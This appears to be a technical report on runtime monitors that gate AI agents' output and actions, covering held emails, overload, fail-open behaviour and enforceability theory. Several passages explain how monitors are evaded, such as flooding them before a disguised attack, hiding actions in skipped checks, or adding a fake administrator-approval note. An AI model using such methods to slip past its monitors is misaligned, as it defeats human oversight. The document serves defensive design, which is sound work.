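| Atomix with the email labelled as the wrong kind of action | 300 |

Every method in the comparison delivered all 500 valid emails. Atomix and two other methods that hold emails let no invalid ones through, but the other two needed 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The saga failed because it had usually sent the email before the task was cancelled. Replaying from a checkpoint failed when it repeated calls after a tool failure or timeout.

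As the last row shows, Atomix doesn't hold an email tool's messages if a developer has labeled the tool reversible. Neither Atomix nor Cordon can hold an action that reaches a tool by another route.

### When compensation fails

A compensating step is another tool call, so it can fail like any other. The database may be offline when the system tries to restore the old address, or the agent's permission to change it may have expired. The system may also lack an input that the call needs. To cancel a hotel booking, for example, it may need a confirmation number that only the original call returned. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) splits compensation into finding the call that reverses each action and finding the inputs for that call.

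The data may also have changed since the agent wrote it. If an employee corrects the customer's address at 3 seconds and the system restores the old one at 5 seconds, the system overwrites a valid change. To avoid this, the system should restore the old address only if the record still contains the version the agent wrote. Otherwise, a person should decide what to do.

Sometimes the system can't determine whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios for testing agents' recovery, includes failures that happen after a service has made a change but before it has confirmed it. If an email service sends a message but the connection breaks before it confirms this, an agent that retries may send a second copy. An idempotency key, a unique label attached to the request, lets the service recognize the repeat and ignore it. Cordon doesn't resend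 an action it may already have sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

Holding actions doesn't prevent every partial failure. If a task has to send an email and make a bank transfer, the gate releases them one at a time, so the transfer may fail after the email announcing it has gone out. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and reports which action succeeded. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a system outside the tools can't solve this, because the email service and the bank would have to agree to act together.

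Even a successful compensation can't change what others did in the meantime. The provider and its other customers can see a booking that Atomix later cancels, and the shipping program can read the wrong address before the shop corrects it. The people who run those programs need their own rules for using data that the monitor hasn't yet cleared.

### When the next step needs a held result

Holding an action can stall the agent if its next step needs the result. An email is usually easy to hold because the agent seldom needs anything back from the email service. A purchase is harder to hold if the agent needs the order number to arrange delivery. If a task has 10 held calls that each depend on the one before, a 5-second wait for each verdict adds 50 seconds. The delay is only 5 seconds if the calls are independent, because the agent can prepare them all and wait once.

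Acknowledging that an action is queued lets the agent continue, but the acknowledgment must make clear that the action hasn't happened yet. Otherwise, the agent might tell the customer it has sent an email that the gate later deletes.

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes agents that start work before they have all the information they need. Tools that only read data run immediately, while tools that change something wait for a final confirmation. Cancelling a call also cancels any calls that depended on its output. The shop's agent could similarly look up delivery times for the new address during the 5 seconds and discard the results if the verdict is "unsafe".

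Releasing an action early can be risky even when a fast detector is confident that it is safe. *SPECMEM* (2026) tested a related idea in simulations of agents that guess their next tool call and run it in advance. Allowing only confident guesses reduced the number of wrong irreversible actions but didn't eliminate them, because a guess could closely resemble the right call and still target the wrong object. Holding every call that its developer had labelled as having irreversible side effects prevented them all, since none of those calls ran early. The shop could apply the same rule by holding every email until its verdict arrives, however harmless the message looks.

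## Monitors that cannot keep up with the load

A gate that holds an email until the monitor's verdict arrives is practical only if the monitor keeps up with the agents. If the monitor falls behind, the operator has to slow the agents down, turn some away, or accept weaker checks.

### How fast the lag grows

Suppose 1,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, or 50,000 in total, and the monitor can judge 45,000. If it divides its capacity equally, it judges 45 tokens of each stream every second, so each stream's lag grows by 5 tokens a second. After 50 seconds the lag reaches 250 tokens, or about 1,000 characters, which is the limit Microsoft gives for Azure's asynchronous filter. After 10 minutes the lag is 3,000 tokens.

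If an agent writes r tokens a second and the monitor judges m of them, the lag after t seconds is (r − m)t tokens. Whenever r is larger than m, the lag eventually passes any fixed limit. A monitor that must judge everything can therefore guarantee a limit stated in characters only if the agents slow down to its speed. The simplest way to do this is to pause an agent whenever it has 250 unjudged tokens. The agent then averages 45 tokens a second, and each token waits at most about 5.6 seconds for its verdict. A gate that held back the text would also meet the guarantee to the reader, but the queue behind it would keep growing.

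The backlog lasts longer than the overload. After 10 minutes, the monitor in the example is 3 million tokens behind. If the agents then slow to a total of 40,000 tokens a second, the monitor has 5,000 a second to spare and needs another 10 minutes to catch up. If they slow only to 44,000, it needs 50 minutes.

### Queues below full capacity

Checks also have to wait when the monitor has enough capacity on average, because chunks sometimes arrive close together. The basic formula of queueing theory gives the mean time a chunk spends in the system, including both the wait and the check itself:

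W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of chunks the monitor can judge per second, and λ is the number that arrive. For a monitor that can judge 100 chunks a second:

| Arrivals per second | Mean time in the system | Mean number of chunks in the system | Time within which 99% of chunks finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 s | 4 | 0.23 s |
| 95 | 0.2 s | 19 | 0.92 s |
| 99 | 1 s | 99 | 4.6 s |

Going from 95 to 99 arrivals adds about 4% to the work but makes the mean time five times as long. An operator who wants short and steady delays has to leave some hardware unused.

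The formula assumes that chunks arrive at random and independently, that one detector handles them in order of arrival, and that checking times follow an exponential distribution. It also assumes that the queue can grow without limit and that the arrival rate has been steady and below capacity for long enough for the average wait to settle. Real monitors break most of these assumptions. If every check took exactly 10 milliseconds, the mean time to a verdict at 99 arrivals per second would be about half a second. If many agents start work at once, such as at the top of the hour, waits can be much longer than the formula predicts.

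The same reasoning applies when several models share one detector. The largest StreamGuard judges a token in about a tenth of the time that the slower model tested by Kavumba and colleagues takes to write one. If the detector made one decision at a time, one copy could serve at most ten streams from that model. Ten streams would use about 96% of its capacity, and waits are already long at that load.

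### Published delays and outages

Average check times don't show the slow checks that hold up a verdict watermark. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a fast filter for users' prompts, reports that one version has a median check time of 41 milliseconds and a mean of 53, while 99% of checks finish within 326 milliseconds. If a monitor requires verdicts from five detectors and each is slow on 1% of its checks, independently of the others, about 5% of chunks wait for a slow verdict. In a response of 20 chunks, the chance of at least one such wait is 63%.

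*Persona Guardrail* aims to finish 90% of its checks within 100 milliseconds, a limit chosen to be a small fraction of the application's own response time. The detector writes a single token, "allow" or "block", so it spends most of its time processing input. Its prompts all begin with the same long instructions, so the server can reuse its work on them. Hardware arranged for this kind of request cut the time per check by about 30% compared with a general-purpose setup.

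Commercial safety services also slow down or fail. Pingoru's *Bodyguard* (2026) records 14 minutes of slower text, image and username checks at the moderation service Bodyguard on September 25. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would have produced 42,000 tokens in that time. On October 27, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported intermittent failures in detecting unsafe topics. Neither notice gives the delay per check or the number of missed checks, so customers would need their own logs to find out which text had gone unchecked.

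### How Borealis works with missing input

Borealis, a research stream processor, was designed to keep producing results when part of its input goes missing. *Fault-Tolerance in the Borealis Distributed Stream Processing System* (Balazinska, Balakrishnan and colleagues, an extended version of a 2005 paper) describes its method, called Delay, Process, and Correct. The user chooses how much extra delay to accept. If a computation normally takes 200 milliseconds and the user allows 100 more, new results must arrive within 300.

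Each input carries regular boundary messages, which work like watermarks. If they stop, the machine reading the input knows that something has failed, whereas a quiet but healthy source would keep sending them. Borealis then proceeds as follows:

1. The machine looks for another copy of the failed source. With a health check every 100 milliseconds, switching takes at most 140 milliseconds.
2. If there is no working copy, the machine holds new data for as long as the user's limit allows, in case the failure is short.
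3. When the limit runs out, it processes the data it has and labels the results tentative. Any later step that uses them labels its own results tentative too.
4. When the missing input returns, the machine goes back to a checkpoint from before the failure and reprocesses everything. It sends an undo message that names the last result still standing, then the corrected results, and finally a marker that the corrections are complete.

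Reprocessing could take longer than the limit, so Borealis runs at least two copies of each step. They take turns, with one making corrections while the other keeps processing new data and sending tentative results.

To test this, Balazinska and colleagues set a delay limit of 3 seconds and cut off one of three inputs to a pair of machines. When the failure lasted 2 seconds, Borealis hid it completely, producing no tentative results and a maximum delay of 2.2 seconds. For failures of 4 to 60 seconds, the maximum delay was 2.8 seconds every time.

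Another test used a chain of four steps with a total limit of 8 seconds. Splitting the limit equally, at 2 seconds per step, led to tentative results during a 5-second failure. Allowing every step 6.5 seconds and leaving the remaining 1.5 seconds for queues avoided them. The chain still met the limit because all four steps stopped receiving boundary messages at the same moment and waited together. For a 60-second failure, continuing to delay data after the first wait brought almost no benefit.

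A monitor could use the same approach when a detector stops responding. It would hold output briefly, then release it as unjudged and send the verdicts later. For text on a screen, one short wait would hide most brief interruptions. An email should stay in the gate rather than be released unjudged.

The comparison with Borealis is imperfect in two ways. Borealis withdraws and replaces every tentative result, while a monitor would confirm most of the unjudged text and retract only what it found unsafe. More importantly, Balazinska and colleagues assume that every machine has enough capacity to keep up with its normal input, so their method handles an interruption followed by a recovery. A monitor that is permanently too small for its load never recovers, and the unjudged text keeps piling up.

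### Load shedding in Aurora

Load shedding means deliberately dropping some data so that the rest gets through on time. *Load Shedding in a Data Stream Manager* (Tatbul, Cetintemel and colleagues, 2003) describes how Aurora, an earlier stream processor, adds "drop" steps to a computation when overloaded and removes them when the load falls.

To decide when to do this, Aurora estimates the load from the cost of each step and the share of records that it passes on. For one input with R records a second, Tatbul and colleagues' slides give a formula that amounts to

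load = R × (c₁ + s₁c₂ + s₁s₂c₃ + …)

where c₁ is the first step's cost per record and s₁ is the share it passes to the second step. The formula also applies to a monitor in which a fast classifier selects text for a slow one. If the fast classifier takes 1 millisecond per chunk and sends 1% of chunks to a model that takes 500, the average cost is 6 milliseconds. If it sends 3%, the average is 16. The agents haven't written any more text, yet the load has more than doubled. An attacker could cause this with harmless text that looks suspicious to the fast classifier.

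Aurora can drop records at random or choose them by value. In an example from the slides, 40% of the records have a utility of 0.2 and the other 60% have a utility of 1. Dropping all the low-value records keeps 88% of the total utility, while dropping 40% at random would keep only 60%. Dropping records near the start saves the most work, but every computation that shares that part of the stream loses the data. Aurora picks the place to drop that loses the least utility per unit of computing saved, and it works out these plans in advance so that planning doesn't add to the overload.

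In simulations with overloads of about 20% to 300%, both methods lost less utility than discarding data equally from every input. Choosing what to drop by value did better than dropping at random. The test streams were random numbers passing through simple filters and merges, so the results are weak evidence about text.

When an overloaded monitor sheds a check, the text still reaches the consumer. The monitor can skip only the slow detector on a chunk, which preserves some protection, or skip every detector, which saves more work but leaves the chunk without a verdict. The value of a check is also harder to estimate than the value of a record. An operator might reasonably skip checks on tool calls that only read public data, but never on shell commands. But attackers can exploit a fixed rule by hiding harmful actions in the output it skips, so a monitor that sheds checks by risk should still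 check a random sample of the low-risk output.

### Backpressure in Flink

Flink slows its sources down when a later step is too busy. Apache Flink (2019) defines backpressure as when a system receives data faster than it can process it. Each step puts its results in output buffers for the next step to collect. If the next step is slow, the buffers fill up and the step before it has to wait. The waiting step's inputs then back up, and the delay spreads upstream to the source.

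Apache Flink reports how many milliseconds of each second a step spends busy, idle or waiting for buffers. These figures are averages over a couple of seconds and can hide variation, according to Flink's documentation. A step that is always half busy shows about 500 milliseconds of busy time, and so does a step that alternates every second between full load and none. In a monitor, the second pattern would produce regular queues behind a detector that seems to have plenty of spare capacity.

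Backpressure suits agents better than many other sources because a model can stop writing until the monitor catches up. A temperature sensor has no control over what it measures, so its data has to be stored or lost. A paused response usually still takes up memory on the model server, though, which leaves less room for other users.

A badly chosen pause can also stop an agent permanently. Suppose the agent pauses at 250 unjudged tokens, but the detector waits for chunks of 300. The agent then waits for a verdict that the detector won't give until it receives 50 more tokens. To prevent this, the monitor should send the detector any partial chunk when an agent pauses.

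### Choosing what to give up

An overloaded monitor has five main options, and each affects the verdict watermark differently:

| Option | Verdict watermark | What consumers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agents down | Keeps advancing at the monitor's speed | The output is slow but still coming |
| Skip some checks | Stops at the first skipped chunk, unless the check is no longer required | Which checks are missing, and for which ranges |
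| Use a cheaper detector | Keeps advancing, with weaker evidence | Which detector judged each range |
| Refuse new work | Unaffected for work already accepted | The request was refused, and when to try again |
| Fail open | Stops while output continues | Everything after the watermark is unjudged, and whether verdicts will follow |

Slowing the agents down is usually the best first response, because every check still takes place. People read about 5 tokens a second, so a reader would hardly notice a drop from 50 to 45. Slowing down works less well for a coding agent with hours of work ahead, or for programs that treat a long silence as a failure. The agent's software should send those programs regular signals that the stream is still open.

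If the overload is too large for that, the operator can refuse new work. The monitor in the example could serve 900 agents at full speed, but with no room to spare. Accepting 720 would keep it at 80% of capacity. The limit should apply to whole tasks, since refusing a request partway through a task could leave a database half updated.

Switching to a faster detector when the monitor is overloaded can greatly raise its capacity. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured delays from 0.038 seconds for a small classifier to 8.6 seconds for large models that reason before answering. The fast detectors often missed subtle or disguised attacks, while the most thorough ones also raised more false alarms. An attacker who knew about the switch could flood the monitor with requests and then send a disguised attack. The operator should therefore flag the switch to the programs that rely on the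 verdicts, but not necessarily to the users who send the prompts.

Some detectors can do less work without giving a weaker verdict. *Protect* (2025) describes one that writes its label first, after a median of 65 milliseconds for text and 107 for images, and then an explanation. The program can act on the label immediately, but the explanation still takes computing time. Under heavy load, the monitor could cancel explanations for text it has found safe and keep them for text that a person has to review.

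Skipping checks and failing open both expose consumers to unchecked text. Skipping is easier to control because the operator chooses which checks to lose, whereas under a fail-open rule like Azure's, the overload determines which are lost. If the operator drops a detector to get the watermark moving, the list of detectors sent with the watermark should change at the position where the detector was dropped.

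### Claude Code without a verdict

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Most read-only actions and edits in the user's working folder skip the classifier, so shell commands and network requests make up most of its load.

According to its documentation, Claude Code handles two kinds of failure differently. If Anthropic's server doesn't review the session at all, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier, by default Claude Sonnet 5, or another model if that one is unavailable. If the server is reviewing the session but returns no verdict on an action, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code fails closed and denies the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it can stop the agent's turn. The documented notice for this case says that "the server returned no safety verdict for the last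 10 responses". This wording matters because a user who thought the classifier had found the actions dangerous might waste time rewriting harmless commands.

Claude Code is less strict with text. When a subagent (a second agent that handles part of a task) finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This makes sense because the classifier has already had a chance to review the subagent's individual actions, and the main agent's next actions will need their own verdicts.

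Failing closed can still cause damage. If an agent has stopped a website to update it and the monitor then denies the restart command, the site stays offline. The operator can approve the restart command before such a task, so that the agent can bring the site back online without a new verdict.

### Retry storms

Programs usually retry a request that fails, which can make an overload worse. Suppose a detector can handle 100 checks a second, 110 arrive, and each client gives up after 2 seconds. The queue grows by 10 checks a second and reaches 200 after 20 seconds. From then on, the detector is fully busy, but its verdicts arrive after the clients have stopped waiting.

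If each client retries once, arrivals rise to as many as 220 a second. The overload can then continue even after the original traffic drops. If that traffic falls to 90 a second, well within capacity, the retries bring arrivals back up to 180 and the queue keeps growing.

Several common precautions prevent this. Each check should carry a deadline so the detector can discard it unread once the client has stopped waiting. A retry should name the same stream and range as the original check, so the monitor can recognize it and return a verdict it already has. Clients should wait longer before retrying after each failure, with some random variation so they don't all retry at once.

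Anthropic's Claude Code retries temporary failures of its requests to the Claude API up to ten times, with increasing waits, before it shows an error. Even with long waits, one request can become eleven. If the client and a proxy each made eleven attempts, one request could become 121, so only one of them should retry. Agents also add load, because an agent whose action was denied for lack of a verdict may try it again.

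### Catching up after an outage

When a monitor that failed open comes back, it has to judge the output it missed as well as new output. Suppose the monitor for the 1,000 agents was down for 10 minutes and missed 30 million tokens, or 300,000 chunks of 100 tokens. If it flags 1% of chunks, the backlog will produce 3,000 retractions. Normal traffic produces 5 retractions a second. Clearing the backlog in 5 minutes would add another 10 a second, tripling the usual rate.

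Each retraction creates work for the consumers. A consumer that uses a model to summarize the agents' output may have to write thousands of new summaries, which moves the overload from the monitor to the consumer. The monitor can reduce this work by combining all the retractions for one stream into a single message. It could also put a marker at the end of the corrections, as Borealis does, so that consumers rebuild their summaries only once. If text is dangerous to leave on a screen, its removal shouldn't wait for the marker.

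The order in which the monitor judges output also matters. If it judged the backlog first, new text would wait behind 10 minutes of old text. Borealis avoids this by using different copies to process the backlog and new data, and a monitor could likewise reserve enough detectors for new output. Within the backlog, the monitor should start with tool calls and text that many people have received. But the watermark can't pass the oldest gap, so judging the riskiest output first may keep it in place for longer.

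Allowed verdict lateness doesn't limit how long this can take, because the period starts only when the monitor clears the text. Output released during the outage stays unjudged, and consumers have to keep the records needed to retract it. If storage runs short, Borealis either stops accepting new data or, if old data eventually stops mattering to the computation, guarantees corrections only for a recent period such as the last hour. A monitor that drops its oldest backlog should report which ranges will never receive a verdict, so that consumers can delete the text or have someone else check it.

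### One long stream among many short ones

A single stream can overload a shared detector if the detector rereads the whole response at every check. Suppose the detector reads 100,000 tokens a second. A new 100-token chunk takes 0.011 seconds to check in a response that already has 1,000 tokens, and half a second in one that has 50,000. About 45 of the short checks could have finished in that half second, and if they are waiting in the same queue, all of their streams fall behind.

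The monitor should give each stream an equal share of computing time, or send long streams to separate detectors. The long stream's lag then grows while the others keep up, and the operator can slow down that one agent without affecting the rest. Taking one chunk from each stream in turn isn't enough, because the long stream's chunk takes 45 times as much computing time. Separate verdict watermarks keep one stream's missing verdict from holding back another stream's position, but they don't help if both streams are waiting for the same busy detector.

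The monitor could also limit how much earlier text the detector rereads, as *Persona Guardrail* does by restricting its input size. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, no check would take more than about 0.05 seconds. The detector would miss any danger that depends on text outside that limit, so a slower check of the whole stream could run occasionally in the background.

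## What has been proved about stopping, delaying and editing output

More hardware can fix an overload, but there are some rules that no monitor can enforce, however fast. Computer scientists have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce on a running program. In this research, a "monitor" usually includes the gate, so it can stop or change the program's steps as well as check them. The proofs assume that verdicts are correct, and most assume that each verdict arrives before the step takes effect.

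### Safety and liveness

A run is the sequence of steps a program takes, and it may never end. A rule that judges each run by itself is called a property. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, used these standard definitions of two kinds:

- **Safety.** If a run breaks the rule, some finite beginning of it already breaks the rule, and no continuation can repair it. An example is "the agent never sends an email after reading the customer database."
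- **Liveness.** Every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the rule. An example is "the agent eventually answers every customer." However long a customer has waited, the answer could still come next.

Some rules are not properties, because whether a run breaks them depends on other runs. Suppose an agent replies "I can't discuss that account." This reveals a debt if the agent says it only about customers in debt, but not if it says it about every customer. A monitor that reads one conversation can't distinguish these cases. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all replies about accounts, but this also blocks harmless replies.

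### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzed monitors that check each step just before it happens and halt the program if the step would break the rule. Such a monitor observes only the current run and has no information about later steps, so it must halt a run that breaks the rule now, even if later steps might have put things right. It must also reject any bad run after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet these conditions, so they are the only properties a halting monitor can enforce. For example, it can stop an agent from sending an email, but it can't make the agent answer a customer.

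Several halting monitors can run together and enforce all their rules, so an operator can write a separate monitor for each rule.

A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. "No customer waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, because nothing can undo a wait of 61 seconds, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the agent. Schneider points out that the same limit becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds. The same is true of limits on lag. An operator can pause the agent to guarantee that no more than 250 tokens ever lack a verdict, but pausing can't ensure that a verdict arrives within 5 seconds.

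### Steps a monitor can only observe

The clock is one example of a step that a monitor can observe but not prevent. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this distinction into the theory. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for 3 time units. A monitor can enforce this. It can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can block the login.
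- The system must deliver within 3 time units of a request. A monitor can't enforce this, because the violation happens when the clock ticks.

The monitor must always be able to prevent the step that completes a violation. A computer must also be able to work out whether the run so far can still satisfy the rule, and the rule must allow a run with no steps.

A late verdict moves steps from the group the monitor can prevent to the group it can only observe. For example, the monitor can prevent an email that a gate holds, but it can only observe one that is sent immediately. The policy "No email contains a home address" is therefore enforceable only with the gate, even if both designs use the same perfect detector.

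Basin and colleagues also consider a rule that requires a program to respond to any failure by undoing its steps in reverse order before it continues. A monitor that can't prevent failures can't enforce this rule, because a second failure may interrupt the undo. A failure can interrupt the compensating steps of a saga in the same way.

### Suppressing and inserting steps

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker judge a monitor by whether everything it lets out obeys the rule (soundness) and whether it leaves the meaning of valid runs unchanged (transparency). A monitor that blocks everything is usually sound but not transparent.

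An edit automaton is a monitor that can suppress a program's steps and insert steps of its own. This lets it enforce some rules that a halting monitor can't, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." A halting monitor can't enforce this rule because the program might pay and then do nothing more. An edit automaton holds back the payment and releases both steps only if the program issues the confirmation.

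Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property. Under such a property, an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a valid state. In the example, the run is invalid after each payment and valid again after each confirmation. Infinite renewal properties include every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

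In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) uses the payment rule to distinguish two kinds of gate for AI agents. A gate that must allow or block each call immediately can enforce only safety properties, so it can't enforce the payment rule. If it allows the payment, it can't take the money back, and if it blocks the payment, it disrupts runs in which the confirmation would have followed. An outbox like Cordon's is closer to an edit automaton because it can hold the payment until the agent writes the confirmation. It still fails if the confirmation has to quote a receipt number from the payment, because the agent can't get that number while the payment is held.

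### Enforcing a rule by delay alone

A monitor can sometimes fix a run just by delaying steps, without removing or adding any. *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2014) describes monitors that do this, keeping the steps in order and releasing each one as early as the rule permits. If a server requires 5 seconds between requests and two arrive at 4 and 5 seconds, the monitor passes on the first immediately and holds the second until 9 seconds.

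Sometimes the monitor has to wait for a later event before passing on an earlier one. Under another rule, a program must release a resource 15 to 20 seconds after receiving it. If the grant arrives at 3 seconds and the release at 13, the monitor can't pass on the grant at 3 seconds because a release might never follow. It passes on the grant at 13 seconds and the release at 28, which meets the 15-second minimum.

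Waiting can also make a valid run impossible to deliver. Suppose a request must go out within 5 seconds and a grant must follow it within 10. The request arrives at 3 seconds and the grant at 8. The run is valid, but the monitor can't confirm this until the grant arrives, when it is too late to send the request. An agent's gate would have the same problem if a login code expired after 30 seconds and the reviewer needed an hour.

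The proofs assume that the monitor computes instantly and that delaying a step doesn't change what the program does next. A rule-based monitor on an ordinary program can come close to meeting both assumptions. A detector that takes a second per check violates the first, and an agent may violate the second by retrying a delayed call.

### True, false or not yet decided

Many rules have no definite answer partway through a run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), give monitors three verdicts. "False" means that no continuation can satisfy the rule, "true" means that every continuation will, and "inconclusive" covers everything else. Here is how this works for the rule "no shell command before the user approves":

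| The run so far | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads two files | Inconclusive | It could still run a command too early |
| The agent reads two files and runs a command | False | A later approval can't repair this |
| The agent reads two files and the user approves | True | The rule forbids nothing after approval |

Their monitor gives "true" or "false" at the first step where the answer is certain, and never changes that verdict. If it had only these two verdicts, it would have to treat the first row as either a violation or a success.

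Output is usually cleared on an inconclusive verdict, not a "true" one. Under the rule "never reveal a home address", the verdict on an unfinished response is at best inconclusive, since the next sentence could contain an address. The verdict can become "true" only when the end marker arrives. For "the agent eventually answers every customer", the verdict stays inconclusive for as long as the run continues.

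If a rule depends on only a limited stretch of the future, the monitor can guarantee a verdict by a fixed time. *Executable Boundary Contracts for Sound Event Traces* (2026) describes such monitors for rules about events in audio.

The delay depends on the rule's structure. If one part looks 3 seconds ahead and contains another that looks 2 seconds ahead, every verdict arrives within 5 seconds and never changes.

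### How much escapes before a stop

These results let us calculate how much output reaches the reader when a stop is late. Suppose a violation is m tokens long, and the stop takes effect at most k tokens after the violation ends. If the agent's output goes straight to the reader, the reader receives the whole violation and up to k more tokens, for a total of up to m + k.

The value of k depends on the design. In the worst case, the violation ends on the first token of a chunk, so the agent writes n − 1 more tokens before the chunk of n is full. At r tokens a second, it writes another rd tokens while the detector works for d seconds, and rs more if the stop takes s seconds to reach it:

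k = (n − 1) + r(d + s)

The earlier timeline had 100-token chunks, 50 tokens a second and a 1-second detector. If stopping takes another 0.2 seconds, k is 99 + 60 = 159. If the violation is a 12-token home address, up to 12 + 159 = 171 tokens reach the reader. At 750 tokens a second, k would be 99 + 900 = 999, even with enough detectors to avoid a queue.

This design enforces the safety property "the agent never writes more than k tokens after revealing an address", but not the stronger property "the agent never reveals an address". The weaker rule is useful when a long set of instructions gets more dangerous as it continues. It doesn't help with a single email, because the output still includes the violation even when k is zero.

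A gate that holds each chunk until its verdict arrives never releases a flagged chunk. It delays the first token by n/r + d, which is 3 seconds in the earlier calculation. The start of a violation can still be released if it falls in an earlier chunk that passed. For example, the first 5 tokens of the address might end one chunk and the other 7 begin the next. If part of an address is harmful on its own, the rule has to forbid that part too.

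The two designs rely on the same three assumptions in different ways:

| Assumption | If it fails when output goes out at once | If it fails with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| The detector is correct | A missed violation continues without limit | A missed violation gets out |
| The lag has a real bound | No value of k holds | The wait has no limit, but nothing flagged gets out |
| The stop works | Text keeps flowing after the verdict | Output gets around the gate |

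The gate's protection doesn't depend on the detector's speed. If the detector never returns a verdict, a gate that fails closed releases nothing, which preserves safety but not liveness. A gate that fails open releases the output anyway, even though it may be unsafe.

Stopping an agent takes more than a cancel button, since some OpenAI tools keep running after a run is cancelled. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way to send one, including obscure ones. An agent with a shell has many ways to send messages. The monitored program must also be unable to alter the monitor, so an agent that can edit files shouldn't have access to the monitor's settings.

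### Where classifiers break the assumptions

Tests of StreamGuard showed that classifiers miss some violations and flag others late. When a classifier flags late, it has needed more text than the formula allows for, so k no longer limits how much output escapes after the violation. Overload also removes the bound on lag.

Better training can reduce these errors, but for some rules it can't eliminate them. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. No such algorithm exists for some rules about what a text means or does, such as whether a program will ever perform a harmful action when it runs. Every filter for such a rule is wrong about infinitely many outputs. Real models have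 a maximum output length, so a complete list of forbidden outputs could exist, but it would be far too long to use. The proof also sets no minimum error rate, so a filter could still be right almost all the time in ordinary use.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a share q of an agent's steps are violations and the detector misses a share β of them, Ray gives the chance of at least one miss in H steps as

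1 − (1 − qβ)^H

With a 5% miss rate and 20 steps, the chance of missing at least one violation is about 1% if one step in 100 is a violation, and 64% if every step is. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which would not hold if an attacker repeated a successful trick. False alarms also accumulate over the steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that models tested on finding errors in written reasoning were less accurate when they judged each step as it came than when they judged the finished text.

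An operator can rely on a statistical guarantee instead of assuming that the detector is correct. The method in Ray's paper uses known violations to set the detector's threshold so that the average chance of an unsafe task stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if future violations resemble the known ones, and the resulting gate can be useless. At a limit of 5%, all 23 detectors tested had to block everything, largely because each threshold was based on at most 18 violations and the standard method needs at least 19 to certify 5%. At a limit of 10%, one detector missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

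Attackers can undermine the guarantee by making violations look different. When Ray added a 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 detectors.

Blocking a step also changes what an agent does next, so tests on recorded runs can mislead. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes with and without a strict gate. The gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 paired episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it.

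Much of the theory still applies if "violation" is replaced by "flagged output". A working gate holds back everything the classifier flags, whether or not the classifier is right. Without a gate, the limit on further text still holds if the operator counts from the last token the classifier needed to raise the flag. The impossibility results apply in full, because a sent email can't be recalled however accurate the classifier is.

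Some rules don't need a classifier. A program can add up an agent's transfers and block any that would exceed a daily cap, or block all messages after the user withdraws access. A monitor can enforce these rules exactly if every transfer and message passes through it. Deciding whether an email contains personal data still takes a classifier, which can make mistakes. The two kinds of check can run together, so the cap still limits the loss if the classifier misses a fraudulent transfer.

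## What a consumer of monitored output can assume

The developer of a consumer usually can't improve the monitor behind the output, but can control what the consumer does before the output's state is settled. By the 1980s, database designers had worked out precise rules for a similar problem, and most of those rules apply here.

### The systems compared

The table draws on documentation from Microsoft, AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI, and on the SentGuard (Yu et al.), FreoStream (Wang et al.) and Cordon (Chen et al.) papers.

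| System | Released before a verdict | Sign of progress | Limit on lag | What it retracts | If the monitor fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, default | Nothing | Each chunk arrives already checked | None given for the wait | Nothing | Fails open |
| Azure, asynchronous | All text | check_offset | About 1,000 characters | Nothing; the client removes flagged text | Fails open |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | Text, until a block | None described | None given | Nothing; it blocks later chunks | Not described |
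| Claude API | Text and tool calls | The stop reason, at the end | None given | The whole response or, with streaming fallback, the first model's client tool calls | Not described |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, parallel input check | Text and tool calls | An error if the check objects | None given | Nothing | Depends on the developer's code |
| SentGuard | Nothing | Each sentence arrives already checked | None; text waits for the detector | Nothing | Text stays in the buffer |
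| FreoStream | Text, while a second model checks a flagged token | None described | None given | Nothing described | Not described |
| Cordon | Local edits, in a shadow copy | The task takes effect | None; outside actions wait | Local edits and queued messages | Nothing takes effect |

Of the systems that release text early, only Azure's asynchronous mode lets a consumer tell cleared text from unjudged text during the stream. The text of a Claude response stays unjudged until the response ends, and becomes final if it ends without a refusal.

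### Dirty reads and cascading aborts

A database transaction either commits, and the database guarantees that its changes are permanent, or aborts, and the database removes all its effects. Until the transaction ends, any other transaction that reads its changes is using values that may disappear. The University of New South Wales lecture slide *Cascading Aborts* uses the term "dirty data" for such values, and reading one is called a dirty read.

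Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in *The Problem*, the opening chapter of their database textbook, give an example with two values, x and y, that both start at 1:

1. Transaction 1 changes x to 2.
2. Transaction 2 reads x and changes y to 3.
3. Transaction 1 aborts, and the database sets x back to 1.

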